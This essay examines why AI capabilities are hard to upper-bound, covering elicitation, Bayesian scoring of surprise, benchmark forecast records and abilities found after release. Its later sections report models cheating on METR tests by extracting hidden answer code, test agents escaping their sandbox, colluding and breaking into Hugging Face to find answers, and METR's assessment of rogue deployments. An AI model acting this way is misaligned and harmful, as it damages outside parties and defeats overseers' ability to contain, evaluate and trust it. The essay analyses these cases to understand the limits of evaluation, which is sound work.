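# Surprise at AI Capabilities as Evidence, and the Attempt to Bound What AI Systems Can Do

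## What it means to bound an AI system's abilities

An upper bound on an AI system's abilities is a level of performance that evidence shows the system cannot exceed under stated conditions. A lower bound is a level that somebody has seen it reach. A company relies on an upper bound when it justifies releasing a model by saying that the model cannot help an amateur make a weapon. A regulator relies on a lower bound when it demands safeguards because a model has already broken into a practice network.

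Most of the argument concerns large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They have kept doing things that informed people had thought unlikely, and some observers conclude that nobody has a reliable measure of the most a given system can do. That conclusion may well be right, but inferring it from surprise takes more steps than people usually spell out, and it depends on what "can do" means.

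### Ability under stated conditions

The same model may fail a question in one wording and pass it in another, so saying only that it can or cannot do something is incomplete. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the fixed mathematical function at the core of a language model, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the wording of the prompt, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the filters on inputs and outputs, and any outside program that acts on the output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the limit on how much text or how many attempts the model gets, the hardware, and whether the tester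 reaches the model directly or through a chat product. Engineers call the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act a scaffold.

On the definition that Harding and Sharadin find at work among practitioners, a model is able to do a task if there exists some set of background conditions under which it does the task reliably. In symbols, write s(M, B) for the success rate of model M under conditions B, and let C be the collection of conditions that count. Then

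ability of M at the task = the maximum of s(M, B) over all B in C.

The maximum depends heavily on C. It may be modest if C contains only prompts that an ordinary customer could type, and much higher if C also allows a custom scaffold or a large computing budget.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average where this formula uses a maximum. It defines a capability as present if the model's mean performance over a range of similar questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A model that fails with 99 prompts and succeeds reliably with the hundredth has the ability under the formula but not under this definition, although *The Master Key Hypothesis* would still class the ability as latent, meaning that prompting or steering can bring it out, rather than absent. An average is suitable for choosing a product, but someone worried about misuse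 needs the maximum, because an attacker will look for a prompt that works.

Harding and Sharadin count a model that has been trained further as a new model, since they see only a difference of degree between adjusting a model and building another from its parts. They still accept a little extra training as indirect evidence about the original. If a model can perform a task after extra training that used very little computing power compared with its original training, it probably had the ability already, and the amount used could be a rough measure of how hard the ability was to bring out. Bringing out a model's abilities, whether by prompting, tools, computing time or training, is called elicitation.

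### Why a success proves more than a failure

Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he correctly sorts a large mixed batch of vases he has never seen before, he has the ability, and doing badly next week would not change that. If he sorts them badly, he may lack the ability, but it may also be that the room was dark, he was distracted, or nobody let him pick the vases up and feel the glaze.

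For a model, the asymmetry follows from the definition. One favourable set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but denying the ability requires a claim about every set of conditions in C. A tester who records a 40% success rate with one prompt and one scaffold has shown that the maximum is at least 40%, give or take sampling error. To show that it is at most 40%, she would have to rule out a higher rate with any other prompts, tools and budgets, including those nobody has invented yet. The difference between what a test recorded and what the model could have shown is called the elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude from this gap that tests can give lower bounds but not upper bounds.

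In Harding and Sharadin's test procedure, the tester tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the model lacks an ability if it doesn't succeed reliably under any of them. This conclusion can be wrong if the tester missed conditions under which the model would have succeeded reliably. A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary explanations for one: the output happened to be wrong on that run, the question was ambiguous, or the marking program misread the answer.

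Successes can also mislead, because a system can give a right answer without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. Memorisation causes the same problem in real tests. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. They propose varying the input to check for such cases. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". A success that passes such checks over many questions gives a lower bound on the ability itself.

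For many purposes, it is enough to show that a model can do something. A demonstration that a model did something dangerous in one set-up can justify a rule, even if the model might be able to do much more. Permission to release a model is harder to justify, because it usually rests on the claim that no such set-up exists.

Some upper bounds hold, and they tend to come from knowledge of how a system is built. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the deliberately trivial example that GPT-2, a text model from 2019, cannot process audio, which is clear from its architecture and training data. Even this bound covers only the model by itself, because a user can run a recording through a transcription program and have GPT-2 continue the transcript.

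### Bridges, chess programs and general-purpose systems

An engineer can put a limit on what a bridge will carry because the question is narrow and the answer follows from the measured strength of the bridge's materials and known laws of mechanics. A chess program is harder to predict, but it can only make legal moves, so the worst it can do to an opponent is win the game. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that a person can follow the games of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and mostly see what it is doing, because it is still playing chess.

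Nobody can list everything a language model might do. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, covers one ability at a time, and Harding and Sharadin observe that most abilities of interest have no benchmark. Some may never get one, because it is hard to write an answer key for a scientific discovery that no human has made, and dangerous to train a model that might design a new pathogen just to find out whether it could.

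It is also unclear what counts as the system. A model that cannot write working malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to do so, in which case the person and the model together have an ability that the model lacks. Harding and Sharadin imagine the opposite case, a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output, and conclude that the model keeps its ability but the model and filter together have lost it. Anyone stating a bound therefore has to specify which system it applies to. A chat product may be unable to do something that its underlying model can do, and someone who steals a copy of the model gets it without the filter.

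### Lines that people have drawn

Many people have tried to state limits anyway, mostly for the technology as a whole. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, used to be one of them. In the late 2010s he considered language models fun toys, and around 2021 he was fairly sure that training a program to predict the next token could never yield more than a few coherent paragraphs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) says he was wrong and tries to work out why such limits are hard to establish.

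He compares the problem to getting to the moon. Taller towers bring you closer, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but physical laws explain why neither will get you there. He thinks critics of language models often reason as if they had a law of that kind, when they only have a series of limits they expect models not to pass, and they propose a new one each time a model passes the last. Three of the limits he lists had already partly failed when he wrote. OpenAI's o3 had solved visual puzzles from fewer than four examples each, at great expense, which counted against the claim that a model cannot generalise from a few examples. Models trained on the chess games of weak players had played better than any of those players, although models were supposed to be unable to surpass their training data. Models had also got round the
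 limit that a fixed amount of computation per token was said to place on long chains of reasoning, by writing out intermediate steps. He found a fourth limit, that models cannot generate new knowledge, hard even to state, since most new work applies old ideas to a different problem.

Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to say in advance exactly where it lies, and to separate what models "can not" do from what they "currently do not" do. He himself suspects that something will eventually get in the way of exponential growth, though he doesn't know what. He grants that anyone who promises a machine better than humans at everything has the burden of proof, but wonders whether that burden shifts once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude. He recommends very wide error bars, since within five years models might outdo experts at most intellectual work or might just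 be cheaper and somewhat better.

Carlini is writing about future models, but an example from discussions among AI safety researchers suggests that finished models are hardly easier to bound, even though they no longer change. The example is the claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research and development tasks, given a strong team working for four years and a tenth of the computing power used for the models' initial training. Most people in the field would probably call this claim false, including many who expect much more powerful systems soon, but nobody has a way to show that it is.

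The direct test would be to let the team try, but no one does, because companies replace their base models (models after the first long training, before later training shapes their behaviour) about once a year and the versions they sell every few months. Four years of work on an old model would be wasted. The tasks that people care about change nearly as fast, having moved from chat to long programming jobs within two or three years. The last models to be studied thoroughly may have been BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, which thousands of researchers worked on for years. New elicitation methods are also still appearing. Models that reason at length before they answer reached the public only in late 2024, and there is little reason to think that no similar advances will follow.

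One can object that "automate 95% of tasks" is loose enough to be true already on some readings. If it meant automating nearly all of AI research, a serious effort combined with past trends might give a fair idea of whether it is true. That seems right, and the estimate would be useful, but it would be a probability, which is a weaker claim than an upper bound.

### The argument from surprise

Put in steps, the argument that surprises reveal a missing measure runs like this:

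1. Suppose that testers had established an upper bound before the event: under conditions C, the system cannot do X.
2. If the bound was true, X could not have happened under C. If X did happen under C, the event refuted the bound.
3. In most of the surprising cases nobody can name a bound that the event refuted. People had expectations, and perhaps low test scores, but no tested statement that X was out of reach.
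4. Their expectations therefore rested on something other than a measure of the system's limits.
5. So the surprise shows a missing measure. For X, at least, nobody knew how far the system's ability extended.

Unlike steps 1 and 2, which are logic, step 3 is a historical claim and needs supporting cases. It is plausible partly because people so often treated low scores as upper bounds. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes a period when people could cite particular scores as concrete upper limits. It reports that this was failing by early 2026, as the timed tasks of the evaluation group METR approached saturation, where the best systems score too high for a test to tell them apart. Strictly, those scores had always been lower bounds, but they looked like upper limits while no system was scoring higher.

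The surprise matters less to the argument than the argument's name suggests. If step 3 is true, the measure was missing before the surprise and would have been missing without it. The surprise does show that the intuitions, trend lines and failed attempts people used in place of a bound did badly on this occasion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar inference in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He expects a clear warning before AI becomes uncontrollable, and says that if none comes, the most likely reason is too little measurement of the right kinds. Narayanan is among the less alarmed participants in these debates, so the inference is not limited to people who are more alarmed about AI.

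### Surprise in numbers

Probability theory can measure how much a surprise should count. If a person gave an event E the probability P(E) beforehand, the surprise of E in bits is −log₂ P(E). An event with an even chance carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a 1 in 32 chance carries five.

A large number of bits proves nothing alone. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses carries 20 bits, and nobody who sees one doubts the coin. The evidence lies in a comparison. Let S be the hypothesis that our picture of the system is sound, and let R be a rival, say that the system can do a good deal more than its tests record. The Bayes factor is

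K = P(E given R) / P(E given S),

and the odds on R after the event are the odds before it multiplied by K. In bits, log₂ K is the surprise of E under S minus its surprise under R. An event counts against our picture to the extent that someone with the rival picture would have found it less surprising.

In an invented example, testers think there is a 2% chance that a model will complete a certain kind of break-in during the next month. Under R the chance is 20%. They give R a prior probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the model completes the break-in, the surprise is 5.6 bits under S and 2.3 under R. K is 10, so the odds become 10 to 9 and the probability of R rises to about 53%. If R were vaguer and the chance under R were only 3%, the testers would be just as surprised, but K would be 1.5 and the probability of R would rise only to about 14%.

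A month without a break-in is also evidence. With the original numbers, such a month has probability 98% under S and 80% under R, so it multiplies the odds on R by about 0.82. If the months are independent, between eleven and twelve of them cancel a single surprise. A count of surprises therefore means little unless we also know how many times a surprise could have happened but did not.

### Objections

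The arithmetic doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. Carlini recalls that by 2021 other people were beginning to see that language models mattered, while he still doubted it. He adds that researchers have sometimes declared a task impossible for language models when an existing model could already do it. In such cases, a person's surprise reflects what they had failed to notice. Memory is also unreliable, so someone who claims afterwards to have predicted a capability deserves little credit unless they wrote the forecast down.

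Good forecasters should also be surprised now and then. A person who accurately gives a 2% chance to each of 100 independent events will see two of them happen on average, and has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Five or more would be a reason to doubt the forecaster's accuracy, since an accurate forecaster would see that many only about 5% of the time. Without knowing how many forecasts were made, we cannot tell whether a list of striking surprises came from a poor understanding of AI or from a good one used to make many forecasts.

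AI has also fallen short of expectations, though people forget these disappointments more easily. Carlini recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicting in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The expert systems that followed, programs built on hand-written rules, achieved little. In March 2025 Carlini also thought that GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, was barely better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and took this as a possible sign of a plateau. Judging by the tests that were saturating in early 2026, GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to later progress. Such disappointments are also evidence that our picture of AI is unsound, but they count against the narrower claim that systems can do more than we think.

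The last objection is that a run of fulfilled expectations may not show that a measure exists, even if surprise points to a missing one. It may only mean that nobody tried very hard, or that people have come to expect the unexpected. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as expecting further transformative capabilities from the next stage of training, without knowing which ones, and adding that "we may not be testing for them today". He will have little reason to be surprised when they arrive, even though he had no upper bound on what the systems could do.

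## Forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts recorded in advance are the most reliable measure of surprise, because they do not depend on memory and a full set includes cases where the outcome matched the forecast.

### How often a good forecaster misses

A forecast of a number usually has a median, which the result is equally likely to land above or below, and an interval around it. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so for a calibrated forecaster, one result in ten should fall above it and one in ten below. Over ten independent forecasts, an average of two results would fall outside their intervals, and five or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

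Results that fall both above and below a forecaster's intervals suggest overconfidence. The forecaster should widen the intervals, but has made no consistent error about how fast AI improves. If results keep landing above the intervals, the forecaster is probably underestimating the pace and should move the whole forecast up. Six misses would all fall on the same side about 3% of the time if each were equally likely to fall on either side.

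Revisions can reveal the same bias. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now, so a long run of upward revisions suggests that the forecaster keeps underreacting to new evidence.

These calculations assume that forecasts are independent, which AI forecasts often aren't. One strong model can beat the forecasts on ten benchmarks in a week, and those ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

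### The record from 2021 to 2023

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper collected the early record in *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay in Planned Obsolescence. Much of it concerns two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. Guessing scores about 25%, and the best model of 2020 scored 44%. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests. When MATH appeared in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and the benchmark's creators thought that larger models alone would not bring substantial progress.

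In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, predicted the best AI benchmark scores as of June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU and had rated the actual result, 68%, incredibly unlikely. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

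The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, whose paper appeared one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the question had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have been too high compared with published results. A commenter on the essay thought that many of the problems were routine, and that the human test-takers had done badly partly because they had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator. If so, some of the forecasters' error came from misjudging the test rather than the models.

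Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the superforecasters. A year later he registered new forecasts for July 2023. The actual MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both forecasts were good, though two are too few to establish calibration.

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning experts about practical milestones instead of test scores. Experts surveyed in 2016 were reasonably calibrated overall, but robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly than they expected, and language advanced faster. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs around 2026, and it did so in 2021. Experts surveyed in mid-2022 did worse. They expected milestones such as writing a high-school history essay to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months.

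### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. To allow for a faster recent pace, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. This left a 40% chance that the result would fall outside the 15-to-40-hour range.

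Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to separate strong models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave more weight to the individual results. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Given very precise specifications, agents had also built programs that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler. She now guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

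This was a large revision. Cotra's three January figures fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale fairly well, and on that curve the chance of 100 hours or more was about 1%. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would require doubling about every 3.3 months.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast gave a 20% chance to a result at least that high, so its surprise is about 2.3 bits. She underestimated progress, but only mildly. Her January median of 24 hours is also closer to 40 on a ratio scale than the revised guess of 100 hours, since 40 is 1.7 times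 24 and 100 is 2.5 times 40.

The score is provisional, since a stronger model could still raise the record before the year ends. METR had also added longer tasks to the set Cotra had in mind. Measurement error matters more, because ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human working times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which runs from about the 27th to the 99th percentile of the January forecast.

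### Why a trend could no longer serve as a bound

In the same Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra kept her 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. She added that for the first time she saw no "solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon".

People had been using the trend much like an upper bound. Suppose, for illustration, that automating AI research requires a horizon of 1,000 hours. Starting from five hours and doubling every seven months, models would need about four and a half years, which seems to rule out automation in the near future. But starting from 66 hours, the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, and doubling every three and a half months, they would need only about 14 months. The February measurement did not distinguish between these cases.

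Cotra also doubted that the horizon would stay meaningful. Long projects divide into parts more easily than short ones, so a month of programming may be little more than a series of shorter tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage one another, they might make progress on projects of any size, and the horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. She thought this probably would not work fully but might work for many software projects.

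The trend was also only a pattern in past data, and no law required it to continue at the same rate. METR's statistical model does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding. The trend did continue through November, when Faisal gave the doubling time as about 3.6 months. Its continuation was a reasonable forecast in March, but that forecast could not have ruled out faster growth.

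### Expert panels and tournaments

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. On the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, though, Cotra and Piper report that the superforecasters' predictions were still too low, while Steinhardt thought the machine learning researchers did reasonably well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, because the questions about 2030 have not yet resolved.

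The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. This horizon is shorter than the 50% one because it requires more reliable success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

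A record that nearly reaches the experts' year-end median with more than seven months to go suggests that they underestimated the pace, although passing the median would not in itself be a failure, since half of all results should exceed a calibrated one. Their median is almost exactly what 1.5 hours becomes by the end of December if the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR used to estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, which would have given about 7.5 hours, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal gave in November, so no slowdown had appeared by then.

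The panel has also raised its broader forecasts. LEAP asks people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One increase is weak evidence of bias, but several more in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance.

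### Famous problems in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 broke more sharply with the past. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by the start of December 2026, AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that most mathematicians were in shock.

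Shock is harder to score than a missed forecast, but LEAP had asked experts a related question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts had thought such an event more likely than not, so the surprise was how early it came. If the chance had been the same each year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% in the first year, or roughly four bits of surprise. An expert who expected most of the progress in the 2030s would have given the first year an even lower chance.

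Successes also have to be compared with the number of attempts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. That is a success rate of about 9%, and they put full solutions at 63% of the 372. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, so we can infer little from the remaining 3,600 or so problems about what the same model could solve with a hundred times the effort.

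### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described very fast progress towards superhuman AI, and several of its early numbers were too high. Comments collected in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, note that it forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the summer of 2025. The best model scored about 75%. One of its curves also reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was still below four hours in May 2026.

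Other forecasters overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of full automation of AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress its author had thought plausible. A later post on the same blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above expectations. Its author at first considered this only modest evidence, since some models will always be better than expected, but Opus 4.6 then beat expectations again, even after they had risen.

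The largest claimed overestimate concerns ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high compared with either company's figure. Naam also extrapolated the index to the best models of 1 September and got a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

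These figures are strong evidence against reading benchmark horizons as a forecast of everyday usefulness. METR had warned against that reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is almost eight times the LEAP experts' year-end median, so his comparison doesn't show that forecasts of METR's own measurements were too high. People seem to have expected too little of AI on benchmarks and too much of it at work.

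### What settles a forecast

Misses like these can reveal errors, sometimes specific ones, in people's models of AI progress. The LEAP experts' median seems to reflect an outdated doubling time, and the superforecasters of 2021 seem to have assumed that MATH scores would rise gradually. Forecasters who find such errors can correct them, and Steinhardt's forecasts did improve after his first attempt.

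It is harder to infer a limit on a system's abilities from this record, because a forecast is about what somebody will observe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's time horizon under different ways of scoring those runs: about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, 71 if testers exclude them, and more than 270 if they count as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. On Cotra's January forecast, 11.3 hours falls near the 9th percentile, 71 near the 96th, and 270 beyond the 99th.

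Even if no cheating is involved, a forecaster who understood METR's methods well enough could predict its published figures perfectly for years without knowing whether a better scaffold would double them.

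## Abilities found only after testing or release

People have sometimes learned what a language model could do only after its developer had finished testing it or the public had started using it. These cases are more direct evidence of unmeasured ability than missed forecasts are, because somebody saw the model perform the task.

### GPT-3

The usual early example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In July 2020, MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* that OpenAI was giving selected outside developers access because it wanted their help exploring what the model could do.

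Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who left to co-found Anthropic, later said that OpenAI discovered while training GPT-3 that the model could speak Italian and write Python code. No one had anticipated either ability. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities.

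Amodei said this at a conference in February 2023. De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023) first published the remark that week in The Washington Post, in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, an article mostly about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted the article as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The remark is fairly weak evidence, since Amodei was recalling events from years before and did not list what OpenAI had tested.

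The reasoning behind the remark is sound, though. If one user in 100,000 would think of trying a certain task, the chance that any of fifty testers tries it is about 0.05%, but among a million users, about ten will try it.

Even a million users may miss an ability if none of them thinks of the right way to ask for it. Language models solve many reasoning problems better if the prompt asks them to write out their steps before answering. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, notes that researchers discovered this well after OpenAI had developed GPT-3. The discovery showed that the same model could score higher on reasoning tests than anyone had known.

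Matuschak takes the example from Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). Two of Bowman's points are that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as developers invest more, and that brief interactions with a model are often misleading. The second point fits these cases better, because GPT-3 had the abilities before anyone noticed them. Outsiders also found abilities in later models. In March 2023 the philosopher Raphaël Millière showed that GPT could run a computer program, not just write one, according to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*.

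Amodei also had a more serious worry, that he could build a model very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking skill when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. No human had told the models to attack Hugging Face. An internal research model was the main driver, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model, also took part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

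When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it described the incident as unprecedented, and Fortune (2026) called the disclosure stunning. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the next day, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI grants that the details would have been hard to predict, but argues that expert assessments and several cyber benchmarks had already led Epoch to expect that such models could do this.

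The break-in required models to find unknown flaws in real software, turn them into working attacks and chain several attacks together. Barry cites five sets of tests that had shown these skills:

- ExploitBench and ExploitGym give a model known flaws and ask for working attacks. On ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's Mythos models once built an attack on a web browser that was more reliable than the best human attempts.
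- FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench come from the security company Irregular. On the first, which uses real products, GPT-5.6 Sol found several flaws that nobody had known about. The second tests attacks with many stages.
- The UK AI Security Institute runs simulated company networks, which both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over.

Barry made the argument after the break-in, when it was easier to see which evidence mattered, although the test results themselves were older. Other people had read similar results less confidently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same week as the break-in, reported that in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". OpenAI had run the model for days against widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model found promising flaws and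 built parts of attacks, but did not complete one.

Irregular's own account, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, is also mixed. It reports that the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. On CyScenarioBench, the model solved seven of eleven scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular judged it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

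Someone who read all this in early July could reasonably have expected any single attack to fail, but would have had little reason to expect every one of a large number of attacks to fail. If one attempt in ten succeeds, thirty independent attempts will produce at least one success 96% of the time.

The break-in did not strictly refute OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 Sol. A different model did most of the work, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate worked together, which OpenAI thinks let them achieve far more than any one agent could have. The agents that drove the incident also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it limited its claim to "the conditions tested" and warned that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools. In August, OpenAI still classed the model below its highest level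 of cyber risk. The statement may have been true, but it was a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do together that same week.

The break-in also did not improve the models' scores on ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, and that its marking program would have accepted it. These agents continued because they had read about a stricter version of the marking scheme. A tester who looked only at the scores would have missed the most serious ability the models showed during the test.

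### Ability, action and safeguards

This incident could surprise people for three reasons. They might not have known the models could break into a company. They might have known this but not expected the models to try. Or they might have expected an attempt but trusted the safeguards to stop it.

Before the incident, METR had drawn a similar distinction between means, motive and opportunity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. This conclusion cannot be scored as a forecast because "plausibly" is not a probability. METR also expected rogue deployments to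 become harder to stop in the following months.

The probability of the whole event is a product:

P(break-in) = P(able) × P(tries, given able) × P(safeguards fail, given both).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the surprise in bits divides into three parts. In an invented example, an engineer thinks it 90% likely that the models are able to break in, 10% likely that they would try if they could, and 10% likely that the safeguards would then fail. She therefore gives a break-in a probability of 0.9%, so if one happens, the surprise is 6.8 bits. Only 0.15 of those bits come from her estimate of the models' ability. She should change her mind about how the models behave and how good the company's security is, but she has learned little about what the models can do.

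Some evidence had suggested that the models might try this. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol was more inclined than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, although it rarely did so. Barry mentions that the UK institute once accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get into the testing system itself. Impossible tasks seem to have played a part at OpenAI too. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

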